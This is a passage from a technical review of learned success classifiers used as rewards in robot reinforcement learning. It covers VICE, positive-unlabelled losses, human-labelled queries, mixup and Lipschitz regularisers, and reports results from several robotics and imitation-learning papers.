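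In this setting, a policy that has fully learned the task scores 0.5. A threshold such as the 0.85 that Johannsmeier and Narang apply to their frozen classifier would stop rewarding that policy. The score also depends on the ratio of positives to negatives in the training batches. With two negatives for every positive, the same goal state scores one third.

If a state is in neither the goal examples nor the policy's states, the formula gives 0/0, and the output depends on how the network extrapolates. VICE therefore corrects overconfidence on unseen images only after the robot has encountered them, so the robot is wrongly rewarded for part of its training.

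The correction can also wear off if the classifier trains only on the latest attempts, because a policy that no longer visits the rim produces no new images of it. Once the rim falls to 0.01% of the negatives, its ideal score is back to 0.91. Keeping old attempts in a replay buffer prevents this. If the rim made up 20% of states during a tenth of training, it still makes up 2% of the buffer, and its ideal score stays at about 0.05. In their large comparison, Orsini and colleagues got the best results when they drew negatives from the largest possible buffer.

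The classifier can distinguish a plausible failure from a success only if the two look different in the camera image. If a clip with one prong inserted and a fully inserted clip produce the same image, the formula treats them as a single state. A policy that always inserts one prong then produces that image as often as it appears in the goal examples, so D is 0.5, the same as for a perfect policy. Adding more negatives does not help the classifier tell the two cases apart.

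### Successes labelled as failures

VICE labels every state the policy visits as a negative, including real successes. If the policy were perfect, all its successes would be labelled as negatives, and the classifier would be trained to tell them apart from goal examples that look identical.

The ideal classifier settles on 0.5, but it can still misrank successes. In the bookshelf task, suppose half of the goal images show the book in the left slot and half in the right, and count only the final state of each attempt. If the policy always uses the left slot, D is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, for the left and 1 for the right, although both are equally good. The average of the logit reward over the policy's states explains why. It equals

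Σ p_policy(s) log(p_goal(s) / p_policy(s))

which is never above zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions are the same. (This is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.) The reward therefore pushes the policy to reproduce the mixture of outcomes in the examples, when the user probably just wanted the book on the shelf.

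A real classifier is also trained on a finite set of goal examples. If there are 80 photographs, camera noise will keep the robot from ever recording any of them again pixel for pixel. The loss is lowest for a classifier that outputs 1 for those 80 images and 0 for everything the robot records, including successes. Only limits on what the network can fit or how long it trains keep it from this solution. Singh and colleagues say that VICE needs a large set of goal examples to avoid overfitting, sometimes several thousand.

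In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) measured this kind of memorisation in adversarial imitation learning, which also trains a classifier, the discriminator, against the policy's own attempts, but uses demonstrations as the positive examples. A simulated arm learned to lift a banana-shaped object. Throughout training, the discriminator recognised the demonstrations it had trained on, but its scores for other demonstrations by the same expert fell as the policy improved. Xu and Denil argue that once the policy's attempts start to look like the expert's, the discriminator can tell them apart only by irrelevant details, such as a difference in lighting between camera images.

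Early in training, the arm's attempts look nothing like the goal images, and Sharma and colleagues note that telling the two apart is much easier than learning to reach the goal. The classifier quickly learns to do so and gives nearly every attempt a score D close to zero, where their reward, −log(1 − D), is almost flat. The logit still varies at such low scores, but once a classifier has separated the two sets, nothing in its training makes it rank failed attempts by how close they came to the goal.

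This is why an adversarial classifier needs its own regularisation. Sharma and colleagues call it critical to their method, and use mixup, random cropping and spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the output can respond to the input. Orsini and colleagues found that regularisation helped more with human demonstrations than with those from a trained policy, which suggests that networks overfit more easily to the quirks of human examples. People usually supply the goal examples for VICE too.

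Researchers used VICE on physical robots despite these drawbacks. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for example, uses VICE with goal images to provide the reward in a system designed to learn without anyone resetting the scene.

### Treating the attempts as unlabelled

To avoid mislabelling successes as failures, Xu and Denil treat the policy's states as an unlabelled mixture of both, rather than as negatives. Statisticians already had a method for training a classifier from positive and unlabelled data, provided that they knew or assumed η, the share of positives in the unlabelled data.

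The method rests on a subtraction. Let L₁ be the average loss on a set of images if all of them are labelled successes, and L₀ the average loss if all are labelled failures. The attempts consist of a share η of successes and a share 1 − η of failures, so

L₀(attempts) = η L₀(successes) + (1 − η) L₀(failures)

The goal examples can stand in for the successes, which gives the loss on the failures without anyone having to identify them:

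(1 − η) L₀(failures) = L₀(attempts) − η L₀(examples)

Adding the usual loss for the positives, η L₁(examples), gives the complete training loss. One more change is necessary for neural networks. A network that memorises the examples can make L₀(examples) as large as it likes, so the difference on the right can fall far below zero, although a real loss on failures could never be negative. Xu and Denil therefore use

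loss = η L₁(examples) + max(−β, L₀(attempts) − η L₀(examples))

where β is a small allowance, zero or more, for chance variation between training batches.

Minimising the loss at each state separately, without the max, gives an ideal score of η p_goal(s)/p_policy(s), capped at 1. Suppose half of the robot's attempts succeed, and a certain view of the mug on the coaster makes up 10% of the goal examples and 5% of the attempts. VICE's ideal score for that view is 0.10/0.15, or 0.67. With η = 0.5, the new score is 0.5 × 0.10/0.05 = 1, as it should be for a real success. The mug on the rim, with p_goal at 0.001 and p_policy at 0.2, scores 0.0025, so a failure that the classifier can distinguish still scores close to zero.

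Xu and Denil compared the two losses on three simulated tasks, with five runs each. The reward network received only images, while the policy received exact positions, so that differences in the results would come from the reward. On a simple walking task, all the methods came close to the expert. In lifting, a standard discriminator without regularisation overfitted from the start and the policy did not learn. Randomly altering the training images made the standard discriminator usable, but the positive-unlabelled version learned faster with the same alterations and got close to the expert. In the hardest task, stacking one cube on another, the standard discriminator began to overfit at about 10 million steps. The positive-unlabelled version did much better but did not reach the expert's level. It also gave high scores to expert demonstrations left out of training, whereas the standard discriminator's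 scores for them had fallen.

The same paper applies the loss to a frozen reward model. A second network learns which states resemble the reward model's training data, and the robot receives the predicted reward only when this network's output is above 0.5. Without that check, policies exploited the reward model. The walker held a walking pose without moving. In lifting, the arm dropped the object and still collected reward because its gripper was out of the camera's view. In stacking, it blocked the camera's view of all the objects. The check removed the reward in these cases, and on lifting and stacking the policies performed about as well as those trained on the true reward. When Xu and Denil trained the check with the robot's states as plain negatives, it overfitted and withheld reward that the policy had earned.

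This check deals with overconfidence on unfamiliar images. It cannot catch a plausible failure, because an image that closely resembles the training data passes whether or not the reward model's output is correct.

### The assumed share of successes

The method depends on η, which nobody knows during training. The ideal score in the formula above is proportional to η, so if half of the attempts succeed but the designer sets η to 0.1, the real success in the example gets 0.2 instead of 1. In the lifting experiment, the discriminator classified almost everything as failure when η was low and as success when it was high. The policy did best at η = 0.5, which Xu and Denil chose by trial and error. They caution that the best value depends on the task and the number of demonstrations.

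The true share of successes also changes, from almost zero at the start to a large fraction once the policy is competent, but Xu and Denil hold η fixed. They acknowledge that this is not strictly correct and suggest using a schedule or a running estimate instead. If every attempt in the training data succeeded and η stayed at 0.5, a real success would score 0.5, as in VICE. A replay buffer full of early failures delays this. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) also sets η to 0.5, but learns from existing recordings, so at least the true share does not change as the policy improves.

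The loss specifies how many attempts should count as successes but not which ones. Xu and Denil write that the classifier's own tendencies determine this. The classifier may therefore count a convincing near miss as a success, whereas VICE would have labelled it a failure each time the robot produced it. Xu and Denil also derive a version of the loss that includes some known failures, which an operator could supply, but they leave testing it to future work.

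Orsini and colleagues later included the positive-unlabelled loss in their comparison, which covered more than 500,000 trained policies. Averaged over ten simulated tasks, it did worse than most other ways of regularising the discriminator, including standard ones such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Part of the gap came from its sensitivity to the learning rate, since it worked best when the discriminator learned at less than a hundredth of the policy's rate. After tuning, it outperformed spectral normalisation on the only two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail. An η of 0.7 worked well on most tasks, compared with Xu and Denil's 0.5. The discriminators received joint and object measurements instead of images, so they had no lighting or background to overfit to. The comparison may therefore understate how much the loss helps a robot that learns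 from a camera.

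## Mixup and human labels for suspected false successes, 2019 to 2020

Singh describes a robot arm whose task was to push a green object onto a red marker, with a classifier's output as the reward. The output rose to 1.0 although the arm had not done the task, because the arm had learned to move in a peculiar way that the classifier's negative examples did not cover. VICE corrects such errors, but the original method was too slow for physical robots. Singh and colleagues made it practical for a physical arm by reusing stored experience and having a person label a few dozen of the robot's images. They also regularised the classifier with mixup, which trains it on blends of images.

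### Reusing old attempts

The original VICE is an on-policy method, so each update uses only attempts by the current policy and then discards them. Singh and colleagues replaced its learning algorithm with soft actor-critic, which learns from a replay buffer and rewards the policy for varied actions, as the derivation of VICE requires.

The classifier's negatives now come from a mixture of old and new policies. In principle, training should correct for this with an importance weight on each stored step, based on how much more or less likely the current policy is to produce that step than the mixture was. Singh and colleagues omit these weights, as Kostrikov and colleagues had already done in imitation learning.

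VICE's classifier also needs an action for every image, but goal photographs don't come with actions. The off-policy version therefore samples an action from the current policy for each goal image. Singh and colleagues argue that this doesn't change the final solution, since a fully trained policy would choose the same actions as an expert. The reward is f, the trained part of the classifier, which in this version depends only on the image.

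### Asking about the highest-scoring image

Labelling every image by hand would give the robot a very accurate reward, but a training run produces thousands of images. Singh and colleagues instead ask a person for one label at regular intervals. Each time, the program picks the image with the highest predicted probability of success from those recorded since the last query, and the person labels it as a success or a failure.

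In active learning, the study of which examples are most worth labelling, a common rule is to request a label for the image the classifier is least sure of. Singh and colleagues found that this worked poorly. Suppose the latest images have scores of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98. The usual rule would pick the image at 0.5, where a label would probably improve the classifier's accuracy most. But if the image at 0.98 shows a failure, the policy is already receiving almost the full reward for it, and training will push the policy to produce more like it. Only an image with a high score can be a false positive that the policy exploits. Low-scoring images are also less informative, because most of them show failures, which are easy to collect.

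In the method that the paper calls RAQ (reinforcement learning with active queries), the person's answers are the only new training data, and the classifier learns from both success and failure labels. If the person labels the image that scored 0.98 a failure, it becomes a negative example and its score falls.

The combined method, VICE-RAQ, uses the answers differently. VICE already treats every recorded image as a negative, so the program ignores "failure" answers. When the person answers "success", the program adds the image to the goal examples. VICE therefore corrects the false positives, while the person's labels help with the opposite error, in which VICE labels real successes as failures.

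The confirmed success also stays in the replay buffer as a negative, but this has little effect. Suppose that the classifier judges images alone, that it trains on equal numbers of positives and negatives, and that the new image is one of 81 goal examples and one of 6,200 stored negatives. Its ideal score is

(1/81) / (1/81 + 1/6,200) ≈ 0.99

Without the person's label, the same image would appear only among the negatives, and its ideal score would be 0.

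### How mixup changes the training targets

Mixup replaces individual training images with weighted averages of two. If xᵢ and xⱼ are two images and yᵢ and yⱼ are their labels, the classifier trains on

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

The images can come from the goal examples or the replay buffer. For each pair, the program draws the weight λ from the distribution Beta(α, α), which is symmetric around 0.5. With α = 1, every weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so 80% fall between 0.1 and 0.9. With α = 0.2, only about a third fall in that range, and most blends are nearly identical to one of the original images.

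Take a goal image, a failure and λ = 0.7. The blend looks like a double exposure, with the mug on the coaster at 70% strength and a second, fainter mug where the failed attempt left it. Its label is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so the loss is

−[0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p)]

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when p = 0.7, which is a logit of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. It rises to 1.39 if the classifier outputs 0.99. For an unmixed goal image, the best logit is infinite.

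Mixup limits the logits only through blends of a success with a failure. In a batch with equal numbers of both, half of the random pairs combine two successes or two failures. Those blends keep a label of 1 or 0, so they still push the logits away from zero. The mixed blends counteract this because the classifier must also output 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 at the right points between a failure and a success, which rules out a sudden jump.

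Singh and colleagues chose mixup mainly to get this gradual change, which shapes the reward. They relied on VICE and the queries, rather than mixup, to prevent exploitation.

The arm never produces these blends, however. When the mug is halfway to the coaster, the camera records one solid mug in the middle, not two faint ones at either end. Mixup helps only if the smoothness the network learns on blends carries over to real images. Smoothing may also raise the scores of near misses too far. To guide the arm, the reward should be higher for a mug that overlaps the coaster's edge than for one across the table, but the higher the near miss scores, the closer it comes to being a false positive.

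### Results on three real tasks

Singh and colleagues gave each method 80 goal images per task. The percentages below come from ten trials of each trained policy.

| | Pushing a mug | Draping a cloth | Shelving a book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Queries without VICE (RAQ) | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE without queries | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| VICE with queries (VICE-RAQ) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
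| Number of queries | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Time steps | 6,200 | 25,000 | 19,000 |
| Approximate training time | 90 minutes | 4 hours | 3 hours |

A person labelled between 0.2% and 0.4% of the recorded images. Either queries or VICE alone was enough for the cloth task, so the frozen classifier's problem there was probably its lack of examples from the robot's own attempts. Queries alone worked better than VICE alone for the mug but worse for the book, and only the combination was reliable on both.

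Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74% (the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The trials test a finished policy, so they don't measure how often a new training run would produce one as good.

In simulation, the researchers ran each method five times on three tasks, starting from ten goal images per task. VICE with queries was the most consistent method, and its success rate at opening a cabinet door came close to 100%. VICE alone and queries alone each succeeded in some of the door runs and failed in others. VICE learned to push a mug in all five runs, with or without queries.

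The simulations also included a true reward for success, which has no false positives to exploit. On the door task, this reward and the frozen classifier each failed in all but one run. A reward can therefore stop the arm from learning just by giving too little guidance. The frozen classifier's zeros on the real robot do not prove that the policy had found false positives, although a policy did find them in the pushing run that Singh describes.

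### What mixup added

None of the comparisons in the main results differ only in whether the classifier used mixup, so they do not isolate its effect. The closest evidence is in an appendix, where Singh and colleagues report trying both mixup with α = 1 and no mixup on the three simulated tasks. Mixup greatly helped with opening the door and picking up a tennis ball, but slightly reduced performance at pushing the mug. The paper gives no figures for these differences.

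The simulated pushing task was also the one that VICE solved in every run, so there may have been little left for mixup to improve. Similarly, Orsini and colleagues found in their large comparison of adversarial imitation methods that regularising the discriminator gave little or no benefit on the four easiest tasks. The best mixup setting was α = 1 on almost all of their tasks. Both projects measured policy performance, not how many failures the classifier accepted, so their results do not show whether any gains came from fewer false positives or from better guidance.

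According to the same appendix, Singh and colleagues also limited how often the classifier was updated. They tried 5, 10 and 100 updates for every 1,000 time steps, and 10 worked well in nearly all cases. Fewer updates make the classifier less able to inflate its logits or memorise the goal images, so this limit acted as a regulariser alongside mixup.

In *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu and colleagues kept mixup when they trained a three-fingered robotic hand without anyone resetting the objects between attempts. One task was to turn a valve to a given angle, and another was to slide four beads to the correct ends of a rod. The classifier used 200 goal images per task, which took less than an hour to collect. The paper lists the mixing weight as uniform between 0 and 1, equivalent to α = 1. The reward was the classifier's logit plus a bonus for reaching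 unfamiliar states.

Without resets, the hand can get stuck near the goal and record little else. A second policy therefore took over at regular intervals and moved the objects into rarely visited states. Its images went into the same replay buffer as the others, and the classifier's negatives came from this buffer. The second policy was mainly meant to make the hand practise from more starting positions, but it also gave the classifier a wider range of failures.

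With this addition, the hand learned both tasks within 17 hours and succeeded from nearly all starting positions, while VICE without it failed from most. Zhu and colleagues also tested versions of their system without the second policy or without a separately trained image encoder, but they did not test one without mixup. Learning from the learned reward was still slower than learning from the true one. In a simulated task with resets and exact object positions, the policy needed about 700,000 samples with VICE and 200,000 with the true reward.

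### Images outside the blends

Every image that mixup creates is a weighted average of training images. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the training data, and mixup gives the classifier no targets outside it. Almost every new image from a robot's camera falls outside the hull. The mug run used 80 goal images and about 6,200 recorded ones, which together span at most 6,279 dimensions, whereas an image of 84 by 84 pixels in three colours has 21,168. Because the hull is flat in most of those dimensions, ordinary camera noise is enough to put a new image outside it.

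What happens there depends on how the network generalises, and most of the evidence comes from ordinary image classification. In *On Mixup Training*, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) studied calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated classifier is correct on 80% of the predictions it makes with 0.8 confidence. To measure the mismatch, the team grouped predictions by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups.

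On CIFAR-10, mixup with α = 0.4 reduced this gap from 0.023 to 0.019. Stronger mixing continued to reduce overconfidence, but with α = 1, the setting that the robot projects used, the network became underconfident and the gap rose to 0.1. The best setting for a robot's reward may differ from the best setting for calibration, since a policy can learn even if every score is too low, as long as better states still score higher.

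Thulasidasan and colleagues also blended the images but gave each blend the label of the nearer class, 0 or 1. The improvement in calibration disappeared, which shows that it depends on the intermediate labels. In another test, they continued training for 1,000 passes through the data. The training loss of an ordinary network fell to almost zero, while the loss with mixup stayed well above zero and the calibration error did not increase. This is consistent with the blended labels keeping the logits from growing steadily.

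The team then trained a network on ten categories of photographs and used AUROC to measure how well its confidence separated familiar images, from those categories, from unfamiliar ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Mixup raised it from 80.6% to 83.3% when the unfamiliar images were photographs of other categories, and from 73.3% to 95.9% when they were random noise.

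They also moved images away from the training data in random directions. The ordinary network's confidence fell at first, then quickly rose again, although its predictions had become no better than chance. With mixup, confidence fell more gradually and roughly in step with accuracy. Mixup thus reduced the overconfidence far from the training data that Hein and colleagues had analysed, at least for this network and these random directions.

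*RegMixup* (Pinto, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite for unfamiliar photographs, using the same measure of separation and a larger network trained on CIFAR-10.

| Unfamiliar images | No mixup | Mixup | RegMixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 88.6% | 83.2% | 89.6% |
| House numbers | 96.0% | 87.5% | 96.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 86.4% | 84.0% | 90.2% |

Mixup still improved accuracy on both normal and corrupted test images. Pinto and colleagues attribute the poorer separation to the network almost never training on an unmixed image with a definite label, which makes it less confident about everything. Suppose mixup lowers the score of a real success from 0.99 to 0.80 and the score of an unfamiliar failure from 0.95 to 0.78. The failure no longer gets an extreme score, but a reward threshold must now fall between 0.78 and 0.80 to accept the success and reject the failure.

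RegMixup adds the ordinary loss on unmixed images to the mixup loss, which lets the network be confident about clean images. The best results came from very strong mixing, with α at 10 or 20. At these values, most blends are close to an even mixture of two images, so they act as examples of unfamiliar images that should get a middling score.

Mixup does not even improve calibration consistently. In *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes, 2020), mixup reduced the average calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 11.6% to 3.7%, but increased it on four other datasets. On photographs of car models, the error rose from 2.1% to 18.1%, with almost no change in accuracy. Maroñas and colleagues argue that a smooth output is not necessarily calibrated. Mixup assumes that the probability of a class changes linearly between two images, but real classes may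 not behave this way. They suggest that their results differ from those of Thulasidasan and colleagues partly because their networks were deeper.

More recent results for mixup are also mixed. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports a calibration error of 12.4% for mixup on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and lowers it to 7.3% by adding training that prepares the network for shifts in the data. In a small experiment on predicting numbers instead of categories, *Mixup Regularization* (2025) found that mixup lowered a model's estimated uncertainty outside its training data, where it should have been higher. Mixup did help the method in *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026), which derives a separate uncertainty score from the network's output. It raised the method's average separation between familiar and unfamiliar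 images from 85.0% to 89.5%.

These networks mostly had to distinguish ten or more categories, with thousands of training images. Singh and colleagues' classifier had two convolutional layers, two classes and 80 initial goal images, so the size of any effect could be quite different. The tests also used images that the researchers had chosen in advance or generated at random. A policy's search for reward is closer to a case that Thulasidasan and colleagues left for future work, in which images are deliberately altered to fool the network.

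## Limiting how sharply the classifier can respond, 2018 to 2021

Mixup smooths a classifier indirectly, by giving it target outputs for blended images. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers also tested regularisers that act on the classifier's response directly. Some limit how fast the logit can change from one image to another. Others limit the size of the logit, or how much information the network can take from an image. Several come from image generation, and the rest are standard in supervised learning.

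### Gradient penalty

The gradient of the logit measures how much the logit changes when each number in the image changes slightly. Its norm, ‖∇z‖, is the slope in the steepest direction. The gradient penalty adds this term to the classifier's loss:

λ(‖∇z(x̂)‖ − 1)²

Here x̂ is a random blend of a goal image and an image from the robot's attempts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the penalty is 4 for a slope of 3 and zero for a slope of 1. Mixup with α = 1 forms its blends in the same way, but the gradient penalty sets no target for the logit. It only discourages sudden jumps in the logit between a failure and a success.

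If the slope never exceeds 1, the logits of two images cannot differ by more than the distance between the images:

|z(x₁) − z(x₂)| ≤ ‖x₁ − x₂‖

The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between their pixel values. Mathematicians call a function that obeys this limit 1-Lipschitz.

The limit makes it harder for the classifier to memorise goal photographs. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and camera noise shifts each of the 21,168 numbers in a mug image by about 0.01. Two photographs of exactly the same scene are then about 2.1 apart. If a 1-Lipschitz classifier scores one at 0.99 (a logit of 4.6), it must score the other at 0.93 or higher. Without a limit, an adversarial classifier could score them at 1 and 0.

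The same limit can make it harder for the classifier to tell success from a near miss. Suppose that images of a fully inserted clip and a clip with one prong in place differ in only 20 pixels, by 0.2 in each colour. The images are then about 1.5 apart, so if the full insertion scores 0.99, the near miss must score at least 0.95. The classifier can still put them on opposite sides of a threshold, but it cannot be confident about both. If the two scores are equally far from 0.5, the widest possible gap is 0.68 for the success and 0.32 for the failure.

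*DecompGAIL* (2025), a paper on simulating realistic traffic, reports that adding a gradient penalty to its discriminator slightly improved how the simulated cars moved but reduced the overall realism of the traffic. The paper attributes this reduction to the penalty smoothing away the sharp boundaries that collisions and driving off the road depend on.

The penalty acts only near the sampled blends, so the slope can still be steep for images unlike any of them. Even a gentle slope everywhere would not prevent overconfidence far from the training data, as shown by the earlier example based on the analysis by Hein and colleagues, where the logit had a slope of only 0.5.

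The formula also penalises slopes below its target of 1. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, tried a one-sided version that penalises only slopes above the target, and got similar results. Another variant sets the target to 0, which penalises any slope. In the large comparison by Orsini and colleagues, a target of 1 was slightly better on most tasks, but 0 was clearly better for learning to hammer a nail from human demonstrations.

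### Spectral normalisation

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. The largest singular value of the matrix, σ(W), is the greatest factor by which it can stretch any input. Spectral normalisation replaces each matrix with

W / σ(W)

so that no layer can enlarge the difference between two inputs. The product of the layers' largest singular values is an upper bound on the slope of the whole network, as *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) sets out. (This assumes that the functions between the layers, such as ReLUs, don't stretch differences either.) Three layers with values of 3, 4 and 2 give a bound of 24, and after normalisation the bound is 1. It holds for every possible image, including those the classifier has never seen.

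Spectral normalisation also counters the steady growth of the logits during training. If the weights of a linear classifier double, σ(W) doubles too, so dividing the weights by σ(W) cancels the change.

The bound can be too loose or too tight. Two images of 84 by 84 pixels can be up to 145 apart, so a maximum slope of 1 still permits extreme logits for very different images. Between similar images, the actual slope may be well below 1, because successive layers often stretch different directions most. The classifier may then respond too weakly to a small but important detail.

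The effect of a slope limit also depends on the units of the input. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the same limit allows logit differences 255 times as large. Orsini and colleagues found that in some of their simulated tasks, a regulariser's effect depended strongly on whether they had rescaled the discriminator's inputs.

### An information bottleneck

Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, limit how much the classifier can know about each image. An encoder network converts the image x into a mean and a variance for each of 128 numbers. The program then draws a random code u from the normal distributions that these describe, and a single linear layer with a sigmoid classifies the code. The training loss is

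cross-entropy + β × (average KL[E(u | x) ‖ r(u)] − I)

E(u | x) is the distribution of codes for one image, r(u) is a fixed normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. If E(u | x) were equal to r(u) for every image, the divergence would be zero and the codes would contain no information about the images. The average divergence is an upper bound on the information the codes contain.

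I is the information budget. Training raises β when the average divergence exceeds the budget and lowers it when the divergence is below the budget. Peng and colleagues set the budget to 0.5, or about 0.72 bits if the logarithms are natural. Telling two equally common classes apart without error takes 1 bit, so with 0.72 bits the classifier can be right at most about 95% of the time.

Suppose the code is a single number, and the encoder always gives it a variance of 1, with a mean of 1 for successes and −1 for failures. Each divergence is then 0.5, which equals the budget. The two distributions overlap, so even the best possible classifier classifies only 84% of the random codes correctly. Its logit for a code u is 2u, so a typical success has a logit of 2 and a score of 0.88. Peng and colleagues compute the reward from the mean instead of a random code, so the noise affects training but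 not the reward for a given image.

The method was tested on a simulated humanoid that had to copy human movements, each from a single motion-capture recording. The table gives the average joint-angle error, in radians, for policies trained with different discriminators.

| Discriminator | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck or penalty | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
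| Noise added to the input | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Bottleneck and gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Hand-written reward, no discriminator | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck did much better than the gradient penalty on every task except running, where the two were about equal. Adding noise without an information limit helped less consistently. Peng and colleagues explain that, without the limit, the network can learn an internal representation in which the noise hardly matters. The comparison used only three runs per method.

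In another test, the demonstration was a video of a running character, and the discriminator received colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. Only the policy trained with the bottleneck learned to run; those trained with an unregularised discriminator or a reward based on pixel differences failed. This setup is closer to a reward computed from a robot's camera than motion capture is, but the video showed a simulated scene.

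Peng and colleagues also tested whether a learned reward still worked after they stopped updating it. They learned a reward in one maze, then used it to train a new policy in the maze's mirror image. In an S-shaped maze, the new policy's average return was −0.14 with a gradient penalty alone, 74 with the bottleneck alone and 156.5 with both, compared with 153.2 for an expert. The noisy encoder without an information limit reached 62, and returns varied by more than 30 between runs both with and without the limit, so the encoder may account for most of the bottleneck's gain here.

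### Regularisers from supervised learning

Weight decay, in its usual form, adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. The classifier can still overfit if λ is too small, and it cannot fit the real difference between success and failure if λ is too large. Orsini and colleagues used a variant that shrinks the weights directly at each training step. They got their best results with λ = 10, much larger than is common in supervised learning.

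Dropout sets each value in a layer to zero with probability r at each training step, so that the network cannot depend on any single value. The best setting in the same comparison used r = 0.5 for the inputs and r = 0.75 for the hidden layer. The inputs were measurements such as joint positions. Removing half the pixels of an image would probably remove less information, because neighbouring pixels are nearly the same.

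Image augmentation alters each training image at random but keeps its label. If T is a random alteration, the classifier minimises the average of

loss(D(T(x)), y)

over many alterations, which teaches it to give the same output for all of them. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of their images, cropped and rotated them, added noise and sometimes switched off one of the cameras. Augmentation only removes the cues that the designer thought to vary. Random crops, for example, won't stop the classifier from using the position of the arm relative to the table. An alteration can also hide the evidence of success, as when a crop cuts off the prongs of a clip.

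Label smoothing replaces the targets 1 and 0 with softer ones, such as 0.9 and 0.1. The loss for a success becomes

−[0.9 log p + 0.1 log(1 − p)]

With a label of 0.9 for successes and 0.1 for failures, the loss for a success is lowest at p = 0.9, a logit of log 9, or about 2.2. The best logit for a failure is −2.2. Vecerik and colleagues smoothed much less, using labels of 0.999 and 0.001. Blondé and colleagues smoothed only the positive labels, drawing each one at random between 0.7 and 1.2. Because the loss is linear in the label, this is equivalent on average to a fixed label of 0.95, so the best logit for a success is about 2.9.

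Smoothed labels limit the logits on the training images but not how sharply the logit changes between them. The logit could still jump from −2.2 to 2.2 between two nearly identical photographs, and it could rise above 2.2 on an unfamiliar image. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026), a theoretical paper on imitation learning, makes the same distinction for a penalty on the squared reward, which limits the size of the reward but does not necessarily make it smooth.

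Orsini and colleagues also tried an entropy bonus, which lowers the loss when the discriminator's output is uncertain. At the best weight, about 0.03, the loss for a success keeps falling until the logit reaches about 33, so the bonus does little to limit confidence.

### How the regularisers compare

Blondé and colleagues found that imitation from a replay buffer needed a gradient penalty. They trained simulated bodies, from a balancing pendulum to a humanoid, using ten demonstrations with about 50 recorded steps each, and repeated every experiment with five random seeds. Without the penalty, the policies collected hardly any reward. Spectral normalisation helped slightly and label smoothing helped much more, but policies trained with both still performed far below the expert. With the penalty, the policies performed close to the expert, and adding label smoothing made little difference.

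Blondé and colleagues trace the problem to the critic, which learns to predict returns partly from its own predictions for the next state. If the discriminator overfits and gives a high reward to one narrow set of states, the critic predicts a high return for those states, and the policy then overfits to the critic's prediction. They call the growth of such differences over time "compounding variations".

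A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that the reward has a slope of at most K, that two states start a distance d apart, and that each time step multiplies their distance by at most c. The difference between their returns is then at most

Kd(1 + γc + (γc)² + …) = Kd / (1 − γc)

as long as γc is below 1. With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, this is 100 times the largest difference in the first reward. If c is 1.02, γc exceeds 1 and the sum has no limit. A smooth reward therefore helps the critic, but the robot's physics also matters.

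The penalty was no longer necessary when the same team trained policies only on newly collected experience. Two of the five bodies learned faster without it, but the humanoid did best with it.

Orsini and colleagues reached a different conclusion about how necessary the penalty is. They used ten simulated tasks, five of walking or running and five in which a robotic hand turned a pen, opened a door or hammered a nail. For each run, they drew many settings at random instead of changing one at a time. They scored each policy by its average return over the whole of training, so faster learning raised the score, and set the scale so that random behaviour scored 0 and the expert scored 1. They compared regularisers by the 95th percentile of each one's scores, roughly the best score a researcher could expect after trying 13 random combinations of the other settings.

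Spectral normalisation performed best overall. The gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay were about equal and only slightly worse. The ranking stayed the same when the team compared each regulariser at its best settings.

Orsini and colleagues needed no explicit regulariser on the four easiest tasks, which Blondé and colleagues had also used, partly because they gave the discriminator a much lower learning rate (0.000001) than the policy (0.0001 to 0.0003). They suggest that such slow learning itself acts as a regulariser. Blondé and colleagues had tested the penalty with one set of training settings, and they limit their claim to those settings.

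In a later version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout and weight decay also make the discriminator smoother. They cite a result that dropout at rate r multiplies each layer's Lipschitz constant by 1 − r, so a rate of 75% would reduce it to a quarter. On this view, both groups agree that the discriminator's slope needs some limit and differ only on how to impose it. The results fit this explanation, but neither group tested it by measuring the slope under every regulariser.

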